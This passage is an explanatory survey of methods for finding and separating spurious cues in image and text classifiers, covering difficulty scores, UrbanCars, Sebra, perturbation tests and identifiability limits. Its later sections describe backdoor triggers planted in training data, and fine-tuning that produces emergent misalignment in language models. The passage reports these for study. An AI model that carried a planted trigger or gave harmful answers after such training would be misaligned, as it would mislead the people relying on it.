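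Moayeri and colleagues found some evidence that points the other way. They ranked the training pictures in each class by the strength of their spurious cues, and an ordinary ImageNet network was significantly less accurate on the low-ranked pictures. This suggests that the cues make pictures easier to classify, at least at the extremes. Mulchandani and Kim used far fewer ski pictures and a different training set-up, and pictures of skis without snow may be unusual in other ways too. The result therefore doesn't refute theirs, but it is a good reason to want the counts.

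### Why counting is harder with four cues

Ski pictures without snow are a poor comparison group because most of them contain people, trees or hills. There may be hardly any ski pictures with none of these four cues. If snow appeared in 85% of ski pictures, people in 80%, and trees and hills in 50% each, all independently, fewer than one picture in 100 would have none of them.

Four cues that are each present or absent make 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so 100 pictures would include about six of each. Six pictures are too few to show how a combination is distributed across difficulty quartiles. Even if difficulty were unrelated to the cues, a given quartile would contain none of the six about 18% of the time. Real combinations are also unequal in size, so many would have fewer than six pictures.

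Cues also come in degrees. Snow can fill the frame or be a white strip on a distant peak, so any rule for whether a picture "has snow" is somewhat arbitrary. Hard ImageNet provides outlines of the objects but no yes-or-no labels for the cues. For its ranking, Moayeri and colleagues order the pictures in a class by how strongly each of five spurious features responds, then average the five positions. That average can't separate the cues, since a picture with deep snow and no people may get the same rank as one with a little of each.

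### How two cues can cancel out

Suppose snow makes a ski picture easier, while people make it harder. People might do so because they also appear in other classes, such as baseball players and volleyballs. These are invented mean difficulty scores:

| | No people | People |
|---|---|---|
| No snow | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Snow | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Snow lowers the score by 0.20 and people raise it by 0.20, whether or not the other cue is present. If every picture has both cues or neither, the mean score is 0.6 in both cases. The difficulty comparison would then show no difference for snow, although snow has a large effect.

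Partial overlap hides part of the effect. Say 80 pictures have both cues, 80 have neither, 20 have only snow and 20 have only people. The means are then

with snow: (80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.56

without snow: (80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.64

so snow appears to lower difficulty by 0.08 instead of 0.20. In general, when the effects of two cues add up,

apparent effect of snow = true effect of snow + effect of people × (share with people among snowy pictures − share with people among the rest)

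which here is −0.20 + 0.20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.08. The same formula shows that a harmless cue can look important. If trees had no effect but overlapped with snow to the same degree, they would appear to lower difficulty by 0.12.

The overlap also affects how easily anyone could find the snowy pictures. If the scores within each combination follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, a random picture with snow is easier than a random picture without it 62% of the time. This rises to 83% when both pictures have people or both lack them. Snow could therefore be close to unidentifiable for someone with no labels, but fairly easy to trace for someone who has labelled which pictures have people.

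### Separating the effects

The most direct remedy is to compare pictures that differ in one cue but match on the others, such as pictures with and without snow that all have people but no trees or hills. This requires labels for every cue and many more than 100 pictures.

Regression needs less data. A researcher could fit

difficulty = b₀ + b₁ × snow + b₂ × people + b₃ × trees + b₄ × hills + error

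which has five numbers to estimate instead of 16 averages. Each cue can be 0 or 1, or an amount such as the share of the picture that snow covers, so there is no need to choose a cut-off. In the invented example, this method would recover the true effects because they add up exactly. With real pictures they may not, for instance if snow makes little difference once a skier is in view.

Regression also becomes imprecise when cues nearly always occur together. If two cues have a correlation of r, the margin of error for each effect grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). At r = 0.6, as in the example with partial overlap, the factor is 1.25, and at r = 0.95 it is 3.2. Suppose half of 100 ski pictures have snow and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The margin of error for snow would be about ±0.12 with no overlap and ±0.38 at r = 0.95, which is too wide to detect an effect of 0.20. If the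 cues always occur together, regression cannot separate their effects, however much data is available.

Editing the pictures avoids this problem, because the snow can change while the other cues stay the same. However, the edit itself might change the score. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) guards against this by comparing each edit with a placebo edit of the same kind. To measure the effect of snow, for example, one could compare swapping a snowy slope for grass with swapping it for another snowy slope.

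Edits are cleanest when researchers assembled the pictures themselves and still have the separate layers. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses such layers in UrbanCars, a dataset where each picture combines a car, a background and a second object. The background under the second object is available, so researchers can remove the object without guessing what was behind it and measure each cue separately in each picture.

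### UrbanCars and shortcut substitution

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for studying two spurious cues at once. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training set, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object beside the car (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The two matches are independent, so both cues agree with the label in 90.25% of the 8,000 training pictures, only one agrees in 9.5%, and neither agrees in 0.25%, or 20 pictures.

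A network with standard training gets 97.6% accuracy when the test groups are weighted as in training. Accuracy falls by 15.3 points when only the background is misleading, 11.2 when only the object is, and 69.2 when both are. The drop with both is far larger than the sum of the other two, probably because the car's shape and one helpful cue together usually outweigh one misleading cue. Tests that change one cue at a time would therefore badly underestimate the risk.

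Li and colleagues then tried various remedies. The table shows how much accuracy changes when each cue misleads the network.

| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Groups balanced by background only | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Groups balanced by object only | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Groups balanced by both cues | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
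| Just Train Twice, first model trained for 1 epoch | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for 2 epochs | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

Balancing means discarding pictures until all known groups are the same size. When Li and colleagues balanced the groups by object only, the accuracy drop from a misleading background became about four times as large. Balancing by both cues worked, but the smallest groups have only ten pictures, so only 80 of the 8,000 would remain. Average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, fell to 71.1%.

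Correcting a spurious cue that shows up in training behaviour may therefore increase the errors from another cue that doesn't.

Alavi explains the substitution with a simple model in which a prediction depends on the sum of the evidence from each feature. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 1, the background 3 and the object 1.5. Evidence for the right label is positive, misleading evidence is negative, and the prediction is right if the total is above zero.

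| What misleads the model | Total before | Total once the model ignores the background |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Background | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Object | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | −3.5 | −0.5 |

Once the model ignores the background, it gets pictures with a misleading object wrong, because the background had been counteracting the object's influence. The object's own strength stays at 1.5. A larger drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network relies more on the remaining cue, although Li and colleagues describe it that way. Reliance may also grow, since the background no longer helps to fit the training pictures and the larger remaining errors increase the object's weight. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

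The lowest total rises from −3.5 to −0.5 in this example. Alavi proves that in this model, making the network ignore more cues never lowers accuracy on the worst group, even when it lowers accuracy on others. The network also doesn't need to ignore every cue, as long as the core feature outweighs the remaining ones combined. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial cues and found the same general pattern.

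### One cue can hide another

The two rows for Just Train Twice show why training behaviour is a poor guide when there are several cues. After one epoch, the first model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The model's errors therefore identify misleading backgrounds after one epoch and are more informative about objects after two, but neither set of errors covers both cues.

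The model of early training from Fazla and Hashemi extends to several independent cues, each of which adds to or subtracts from how fast a sample becomes easier. Suppose the core feature contributes 1, the background 1.8 and the object 0.4. Half the sum gives the growth rate of the margin:

- 1.6 if both cues agree with the label
- 1.2 if only the object misleads
- −0.2 if only the background misleads
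- −0.6 if both mislead

A picture with a misleading object still becomes easy quickly, because its background helps. If variation in the cars moves each rate up or down by as much as 0.5, pictures with a misleading object have rates from 0.7 to 1.7, and those with two helpful cues have rates from 1.1 to 2.1. These ranges overlap, so many pictures in the two groups would get similar difficulty scores. No picture with a misleading background would have a rate above 0.3. The scores would therefore clearly separate the pictures with a misleading background from the rest, but only partly separate those with a misleading object, even though the two cues are equally common.

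Knowing what the cues are doesn't always solve the problem either. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tests a method that removes named cues from a pretrained model's internal representation. On UrbanCars, worst-case accuracy was 38.71% without removal. When the method used expert-written descriptions of both cues, accuracy was 30.65% with one type of classifier and 17.74% with another. This is probably because the two cues also overlap inside the model. The directions that represent them have a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 would mean they were unrelated.

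### Sebra: ranking pictures by how spurious they are

If a strong cue hides a weaker one, it might help to remove the samples that the strong cue explains and see what the network learns next. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri et al., 2025) bases a method on this idea and gives the example of cows photographed on grass in daylight and camels in the desert at night. A network first separates them by background. Without the pictures that the background explains, it learns to use the lighting, and only after that the animals themselves.

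Sebra repeats three steps in every epoch:

1. Find the samples whose right class now has a probability above a threshold, which is 0.75 for UrbanCars. Add them to the ranking and remove them from training.
2. Give each remaining sample a weight of p^(1/β), where p is the probability of its right class and β is a setting. With β = 1.25, a sample at p = 0.7 gets a weight of 0.75 and one at p = 0.1 gets 0.16.
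3. Train on the remaining samples with those weights.

Samples that leave earlier are ranked as more spurious. Kappiyath and colleagues compared this ranking with the true order in UrbanCars, which runs from pictures where both cues agree with the label to pictures where neither does. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. They also tested on a version of CelebA where the task is to recognise smiles and the cues are age and gender.

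| Ranking | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Order of learning in standard training | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Ranking with human help | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sebra | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Removing the learned samples alone raised the UrbanCars figure from 0.12 to 0.79, which was most of the improvement, and the weights added the rest. In standard training, the network learned the object and the type of car at about the same time, so the order of learning couldn't separate them. With Sebra, they peaked at different times. Whether a cue is identifiable can therefore depend on the training procedure, even when the data and the network stay the same.

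The comparison with the human-aided ranking may be less favourable than it looks. About 82% of all pairs of UrbanCars training pictures are tied in the true order, and tau-b penalises a ranking that puts one picture in a tied pair ahead of the other. A ranking with no ties could therefore score at most about 0.43 on the training set, and if the human-aided ranking had no ties, its score of 0.40 was close to that maximum.

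Kappiyath and colleagues then used the ranking to train a second network that is less sensitive to the cues. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 33.2% with standard training to 73.8%, close to the 75.7% of a method that needs labels for both cues. Sebra's result had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over four runs, so the improvement is much larger than the variation between runs. Alavi instead trained networks on edited pictures. When the edits came from a library that included the right ones for the cues in UrbanCars, this did better on that dataset than methods that use group labels. It did worse when a program had to generate the edits.

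Sebra also has practical limits. Kappiyath and colleagues chose its settings for UrbanCars and CelebA using a small validation set with cue labels. They warn that it is sensitive to wrong labels and can fail when classes are very unequal in size, as they are in the ski and dog sled data. But the ranking led them to an unplanned third cue in UrbanCars, a link between car colour and the urban class.

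Sebra's central assumption is that samples with more spurious features are easier to learn. Kappiyath and colleagues support this with loss curves from UrbanCars, where both cues are strong and make pictures easier to learn. The assumption fails when one cue makes samples easier to learn and another makes them harder. If Sebra ranked the invented ski pictures by mean difficulty, from easiest to hardest, those with only snow would come first, those with both cues would tie with those that had neither, and those with only people would come last.

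## Can other signals find the samples that difficulty scores miss?

A glasses detector would find the men with glasses even though difficulty scores do not. It is less clear whether any other signal from the trained model would find them without a hint. Mulchandani and Kim tried two signals, training accuracy under strong weight decay and difficulty scores, and both measure how well the network fits a sample. Fazla and Hashemi's two-stage score also comes from losses, and it works only when the model learns the cue first.

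Newer methods measure how a prediction reacts to a changed input, or how training changes the model's weights. Others use a second model to guess the cue. No published study appears to test any of them on Mulchandani and Kim's eyeglasses data or their version of Hard ImageNet, so their performance there has to be inferred from results on other cues, most of which are strong.

### Blurring images after training

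The signal in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, by Nilesh Kumar, needs only a fully trained network. Kumar blurs every training image and records whether the predicted label changes. The blur spans roughly a tenth of the image's width, so it removes fine detail but keeps large shapes and colours.

The idea is that a Waterbirds network labels most images by a shared rule based on the background. It has to memorise the exceptions one by one, and Kumar expects a memorised prediction to break more easily. The results fit this:

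| Group | Training images | Share whose label flips |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

Of the 462 images that flip, 169 (36.6%) show a bird on the wrong background, compared with 5% of the whole training set. Kumar then retrains the network, sampling flipped and unflipped images of each class equally often, which raises worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using true group labels instead raises it to 85.8%, so sampling by flips achieves about four fifths of that improvement, although most flipped images are false alarms. Kumar's explanation is that giving an ordinary image extra weight does little harm.

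This result comes from one run on one dataset with one blur size, and memorisation may not be the reason the method works. Blurring a picture of a landbird on a lake removes much of the bird but leaves the lake, so a network that uses both would predict "waterbird" even if it had memorised nothing. Kumar's preliminary finding that the signal gets worse at earlier checkpoints doesn't show which explanation is right, because early in training the network already classifies many of these birds as waterbirds, and blurring cannot flip those predictions. A better test would hide the background and leave the bird sharp. If predictions for birds on the wrong background still flipped more often, memorisation would be the more likely explanation.

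The difference matters for a weak cue. The eyeglasses data has no exceptions to memorise, but a strong blur would remove thin frames along with the details of the face. Suppose a man's face supplies evidence of −0.5 for "man" and his glasses supply 1.5. The network labels him correctly, but the label flips when the glasses are removed. A man whose face supplies 3 keeps his label either way. The flipped images might then include the men with glasses whose faces are hard to classify, who seem to do most of the harm, and miss most of the other men with glasses. They would also include men without glasses whose faces depend on fine detail, and the two groups couldn't be separated by the flips alone.

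### Removing one patch at a time

A more local version of the same idea uses vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process them as a list. Removing a patch from the list, instead of painting over it, avoids the odd-looking images that masking produces. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) drops each of an image's 196 patches in turn and records how much the probability of the right class falls. It then divides the largest fall outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch is outside the box.

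This scores every image without group labels, and Kang and colleagues used it to find cues such as watermarks in ImageNet. But it requires a box around each object and 197 passes through the network per image, compared with two for the blur test.

It would probably miss the eyeglasses, because any box around a person's face contains them. Hard ImageNet looks like a better match, since it includes object outlines and its cues are mostly in the surroundings. But snow can cover a hundred patches, and removing one leaves ninety-nine, so a network could rely heavily on snow without any single patch having much influence. Removing larger regions would help, but someone would have to choose them.

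### The main direction of a fine-tuning update

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for the cue in the model's weights. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. If the examples in that dataset share an incidental property, such as a political slant, the model can learn it along with the task.

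The total change in a weight matrix is roughly proportional to the sum of the pushes (gradients) from the individual examples. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that each push has two parts. The spurious part points in the same direction for every example and varies only in size. The task part is spread over many directions, because a task such as writing code has many subtopics. Adding up the pushes reinforces the spurious parts along one direction, which should be the largest in the total. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds that direction without labels.

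Their theorem says how well the direction it finds matches the true one:

match ≥ 1 − 2T / (S√r) − noise

Here S is the average size of the spurious push, T is the average size of the task push, and r is the number of directions the task is spread over. The match is 1 if the two directions agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The noise term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples.

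For a task with r = 25 and no noise, the match is at least 0.96 if the spurious push is ten times the task push. The formula gives 0.60 if the two are equal, and −3 if the spurious push is a tenth of the task push. A match can't be below zero, so −3 guarantees nothing. Only the first case is clearly within the theorem's assumptions, which require S to be much larger than T. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues accept that the guarantee becomes empty otherwise. They see this as an advantage, because they then don't claim that the method has found a spurious factor that isn't dominant, but it is a serious limitation when a weak cue still does harm.

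Low coverage makes the problem worse by shrinking S, which is an average over all the examples. In the 10% version of the eyeglasses data, with classes of equal size, only one person in 20 wears glasses. If each example with glasses pushed as hard on the glasses direction as the average example pushes on the task direction, S would be a twentieth of T.

To test the method, they fine-tune a model once and find the main direction in each weight matrix they changed. They then fine-tune the original model again, removing the part of every gradient that lies along that direction. Two of their three datasets cause emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

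| Fine-tuning data | What they measured | Ordinary fine-tuning | Direction blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Right-leaning financial advice | Rise in the probability of a right-leaning answer | 13.7 points | 6.1 points |

The figures for misaligned answers leave out incoherent ones. The models still learned their tasks. On the code dataset, 92.3% of completions contained a vulnerability, as the training intended, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In the same experiment, a direction estimated from labelled answers worked less well, with 3.3% misaligned answers after two epochs. This comparison is good evidence that the unlabelled method finds something real.

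None of these experiments tests a weak cue, because Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where their assumptions plausibly hold. The political dataset comes closest, because only about 70% of its documents have the spurious factor, a right-leaning slant, and the rest are neutral. Even there, blocking the direction removed more than half of the drift.

The method also finds a direction in the model, not the samples responsible for it. Measuring how strongly each example pushes along that direction might identify the most harmful ones. In the logistic model of the eyeglasses, only examples with glasses push on the weight for glasses, and those with hard faces push the most. The political data would be a good test, since every document is already labelled for slant. This approach would only work if the direction were right, which again requires a dominant cue.

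### Asking another model what the cue might be

Weak cues are much easier to detect from the inputs directly than from difficulty scores. Differences between faces hide the small effect that glasses have on difficulty scores, but they hardly affect a glasses detector.

A small sample is then enough. In a random sample of 100 men and 100 women from the 10% version of the eyeglasses data, about ten of the men will wear glasses and none of the women will. If glasses were equally common in both classes, all ten wearers would be men in only about one in 1,300 such samples. With 200 of each and 20 wearers, all 20 would be men in fewer than one in a million samples, so a researcher could test hundreds of possible cues and still be confident that this one was not due to chance.

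Something has to propose the cue, however, and *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to do so. For each type of object, GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear in the same picture. An object detector then scores every picture for each of these possible cues, and the researchers compare how often a model recognises the object in the 50 pictures with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. They tested all 15 classes of Hard ImageNet. For dog sleds, snow made the largest difference in three of the six models, between 13 and 22 percentage points.

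The results for skis are much less convincing. The largest differences were between 2 and 6 points, and the cue differed between models, including a helmet, a backpack and a chairlift. With 50 pictures on each side, 2 points is a single picture, and choosing the largest of many differences makes a chance result likely. Hosseini and colleagues found larger differences than random rankings produce, but that doesn't show that any particular cue is real. They tested ready-made models that answer questions about pictures, whereas Mulchandani and Kim's classifier learned from a small set of ski and dog sled pictures and may rely on different cues.

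Finding the samples that carry a cue is routine once the cue has been named. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reuses the SpurLens search and sorts images into four groups by whether the object and the cue are present. Many remedies for spurious correlations need these groups.

### Testing a cue by editing the input

A pattern in the data is only a problem if the model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine a search for cues in text with a test of whether a classifier relies on them:

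1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false.
2. The programs run on the training examples. A pattern survives if it goes with one label significantly more often than with the others, in two separate parts of the data.
3. Among examples with a different correct label, the classifier must choose the associated label more often when the pattern is present.
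4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. If the probability of the associated label falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

On MultiNLI, 625 proposals led to ten patterns. The editing test confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, two widely used language models. Six of the ten go with contradictions, and some of these are rare:

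| Pattern | Share of contradictions | Fall in probability after removal | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in the second sentence | 31.6% | 7.9 points | Both |
| A word like "never" in only one sentence | 6.4% | 8.6 points | Both |
| "There" or "is" in the first sentence, "no" in the second | 4.2% | 6.8 points | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | 2.0% | 6.7 points | BERT |
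| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | 1.6% | 10.1 points | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | 1.0% | 7.4 points | Neither |

(The share for negation is higher than the 16% in the usual MultiNLI groups because this list also includes "not" and contractions such as "don't".)

This is the best evidence that such a search can find cues with low coverage. A pattern in 1.6% of a class is far rarer than glasses among the men. But it doesn't test an unidentifiable cue, since nobody has compared the difficulty of sentence pairs with and without these patterns. Most of the rare patterns also include a negation word, so they overlap with the common one. Ravuru and Srivastava usually remove overlapping patterns together, and note that the fall in probability is therefore an upper limit on what each contributes.

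The last row is doubtful evidence that a model can ignore a strong pattern in its data, though the paper presents it that way. Too little data explains the result at least as well. The average fall of 7.4 points is larger than for two of the patterns that passed, so this pattern must have failed on statistical significance. The sample of 5,000 sentence pairs would include only about 17 contradictions that contain it.

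The editing test can also show that a model does not rely on a suspected pattern. On two sets of film reviews, it found no reliance on any of the 13 patterns tested, such as a list of strongly negative adjectives. These words appear in negative reviews because they express the reviewer's opinion, and rewriting a review in other words with the same meaning barely changed the prediction.

The third step would fail on the eyeglasses data because no training example has the cue and a different label. A researcher would have to go straight to editing, for instance by drawing glasses on photographs of women.

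### What edits and searches cost

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) corrects for the side effects of editing with a control edit, much like Alavi's placebo edits:

reliance = error rate after the misleading edit − error rate after the control edit

If drawing glasses on images of women made a classifier wrong 30% of the time, and drawing a sticking plaster of about the same size made it wrong 8% of the time, its reliance on glasses would be the difference, 22 percentage points. The choice of control matters because a plaster that covers the eyebrows also hides part of the core feature.

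Some pictures can't be edited well. *DDB* (2025) describes using an image generator to edit training pictures. In CelebA, its system for finding hair struggled, and edited pictures of people who were bald or wearing hats came out corrupted and had to be discarded. In MetaShift, some dogs were so small that the system selected another part of the picture. Discarding the failures is sensible, but the result then describes only the pictures that are easy to edit. With glasses, those might be pictures of thin frames, which hide less of the face than dark lenses do. Text is easier to edit, but some rewrites still change the right answer. When Ravuru and Srivastava had 100 of their accepted rewrites checked, the right answer had stayed the same in 94.

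A larger problem is that a search can find only the cues that have been proposed. In SpurLens, GPT-4 proposes cues from the object's name without looking at the dataset. It can suggest snow for skis, but it would have no reason to suggest a cue peculiar to one dataset, such as the line of altered pixels in CIFAR-10S. Hosseini and colleagues also remove cues that an object detector would struggle with, such as sunlight. UNMASK does look at the data, but it can't express a topic or a writing style as a simple true-or-false program. On a large set of online comments, where the task is to detect toxic ones and the known cues are mentions of eight identity groups, it found six and missed "male" and "female".

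A language model that looks for patterns in a sample can also miss a cue that is too rare in that sample. In Mulchandani and Kim's MultiNLI experiment, the harmful "never" was in only 100 of 57,498 contradictions, so a balanced sample of 5,000 pairs would contain about three of them. Even if the model noticed the word, three contradictions out of three would occur by chance about once in 27 tries, which is far too often when testing hundreds of patterns. Running the same one-line program on all the training pairs would find all 100 and make the pattern unmistakable, since every one is a contradiction. For a cue this simple, counting every word in the full dataset would take less computation than asking a language model to guess from a sample.

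## When can no method separate the spurious from the core feature?

Without outside knowledge, the training data sometimes give no way to tell which of two features is the core one. For example, a researcher can find by counting words that "never" appears only in contradictions, but has to understand what a contradiction is to know that the word is a spurious feature. This limit is stronger than the one Mulchandani and Kim describe, which concerns only what a model's training behaviour reveals about individual samples.

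### Perfect correlation

The clearest case is a dataset in which two features always occur together. Suppose a programmer wants a classifier that tells computer code from prose, but all the code in the training set is in Spanish (in its comments and variable names, say) and all the prose is in English:

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Labelled "code" | No samples |
| Prose | No samples | Labelled "prose" |

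Either label could go in each empty cell, so four rules fit the training data perfectly:

| What counts as "code" | English code | Spanish prose |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that is code | "code" | "prose" |
| Anything in Spanish | "prose" | "code" |
| Anything that is code or in Spanish | "code" | "code" |
| Only code in Spanish | "prose" | "prose" |

A million more samples of the same two kinds would not eliminate any of the rules that fit the data. Each additional feature that matches the labels increases the number of such rules. With three such features, there are eight combinations of feature values, six of which have no samples, so 64 rules fit. Comparing the difficulty of samples can't help either, because every sample in the class has the cue and there are none without it for comparison.

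A trained model still has to give some answer for the empty cells. In a 2026 experiment, researchers used 37 text features, such as language, formal tone and lying, to study what Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, does in this situation. They could build a two-by-two grid like the one above for 663 pairs of features. Each pair can be correlated in two directions (Spanish code and English prose, or English code and Spanish prose), which makes 1,326 contests. In each contest, they trained classifiers on two opposite cells and tested them on the other two. Some classifiers were fine-tuned models, and others were probes, which are simple linear classifiers that use the model's internal activations and leave the model unchanged.

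The classifiers generally followed whichever feature was stronger, where strength is a single number per feature:

preference for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The preference is the log-odds of the label that A points to, averaged over the two test cells. If language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3 (invented numbers), the difference of 5 would mean odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of the label that language points to. To test the formula, the researchers left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from all the other pairs, and predicted the winner of the omitted pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of the pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

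A feature's strength has little to do with whether a programmer cares about it. Language and "leetspeak" (writing 3 for e and 0 for o) were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies would therefore tend to learn whatever else the lying passages had in common. Switching models would rarely help, since the strengths from fine-tuning had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 with those of four other models.

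The formula has exceptions. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label, and training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned. For a few pairs, the learned feature depended on the direction of the correlation. A model trained on confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained on confident, sad passages and hedged, happy ones learned confidence. Language models wrote and checked most of the passages, and the researcher who wrote up the results gave the overall picture only about an 80% chance of being right.

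When the data doesn't show which feature is the intended one, the programmer can specify it in the prompt. Fine-tuned models given such a prompt shifted towards using the intended feature in the large majority of cases. Probes hardly shifted, even though the instruction came before the passage. This is probably because the instruction changes the model's answer but barely changes its representation of the passage, which is all the probe uses.

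### Planted triggers

In a backdoor attack, an attacker deliberately creates a misleading feature by adding a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to a few training images and giving them all the same label. Adding the trigger to another image later can make the model assign that label to it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no defence can recognise a trigger without assumptions about the data or the attack, because a trigger is just another feature that correlates with a label.

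Two examples from ImageNet support this. In the first, computer-generated hats were pasted onto pictures of cats, and the labels were left correct. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. In the second, the training set was unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was still enough to make the model label it "tennis ball", so the ball works as a trigger even though nobody planted it.

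The examples are not a proof, but their logic is sound. Photographers could happen to take many pictures of cats in hats, and the resulting dataset might be the same as one that an attacker had altered. A program given only the dataset has to return the same answer in both cases.

Triggers can sometimes still be detected by making assumptions about the data or the trigger, as existing defences do. For example, an identical red square in 500 photographs is suspicious because we know something about how photographs usually look. Some defences assume that altered images form a separate cluster in the model's internal representations, and others assume that the trigger is small. Attackers who know the assumption can design a trigger that violates it. A hat used as a trigger, for instance, is too large for some defences to detect.

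Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by the effect of one more training sample:

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average output on samples that have the feature but were not in its training set, when exactly k of its training samples have the feature. It was measured for a red square in 1% of CIFAR-10 images by training 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data.

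The assumption suits backdoors better than ordinary spurious features, since the strongest feature in an ordinary dataset may well be the core one. A method that relies on this assumption would probably also miss the eyeglasses. The attacker relabels images that contain a red square, so for most of them only the square can explain the new label, and each extra image can change the model's output a lot. A model can recognise most men with glasses by their faces, so adding another such image should matter less.

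### When no cell is empty

Even a dataset with every combination of features and labels can leave the core feature undetermined. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with handwritten digits in two colours, where both the shape and the colour usually match the label:

| | Colour matches the label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
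| Shape does not match | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour 85%. Perhaps the shape determines the label, with random errors in a quarter of cases, and someone then picked colours that mostly match the label. Or perhaps the colour determines the label, with errors in 15% of cases, and someone then picked shapes to match the label. Both processes produce exactly this table, so no method that uses only inputs and labels can tell them apart.

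Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. The reason is that the probability of any combination can be broken down starting from either feature:

P(shape) × P(label | shape) × P(colour | label, shape) = P(colour) × P(label | colour) × P(shape | label, colour)

Any dataset could have been produced by a process in which the supposed cue came first and the label depended on it. The general proof doesn't construct the separate data sources required for this process, but they are easy to add because any overall frequency can be an average of two different frequencies.

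Data from separate environments, such as different countries, can break the tie. Suppose the digits came from two environments of equal size. The two histories could then look like this:

| How often the feature matches the label | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, if shape is the core feature | 75% | 75% |
| Colour, if shape is the core feature | 80% | 90% |
| Shape, if colour is the core feature | 80% | 70% |
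| Colour, if colour is the core feature | 85% | 85% |

The core feature is the one whose link to the label stays the same across environments. Anyone who knows which environment each digit came from can check this, but once the environments are mixed together, the two features can no longer be told apart.

Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested several methods on new digits whose spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

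| Method | Accuracy when shape is core | Accuracy when colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure, which focuses on a first model's errors | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL, which uses a first model to guess the environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, given the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only the method that was given the environments did well both when shape was core and when colour was core. EIIL assumes that the first model has learned the spurious feature. This is true when shape is core, because standard training picks up the colour, but when colour is core the assumption makes EIIL discard the right feature. Lin and colleagues point out that Just Train Twice depends on a similar assumption. It therefore succeeds on Waterbirds partly by luck, because the background happens to be both the easier feature to learn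 and the irrelevant one.

### Where environments can come from

Few datasets come with labelled environments, but many have other information attached, such as the time or place of each photograph. Lin and colleagues work out what this information must be like for their method to use it:

- Once the core feature is known, the extra information must not help to predict the label any further.
- For every spurious feature, there must be some way to split the data by the extra information so that the feature's link to the label changes.

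They also show that splits computed from the inputs and labels can break the first requirement. Environments therefore have to come from outside the classifier's training data, or from an assumption like the one EIIL makes.

One test used CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as the spurious feature. The method had no gender labels. When it could use one other attribute, such as whether the person looks young, its accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as with standard training. Accuracy rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given environments based on gender, reached 75.0%.

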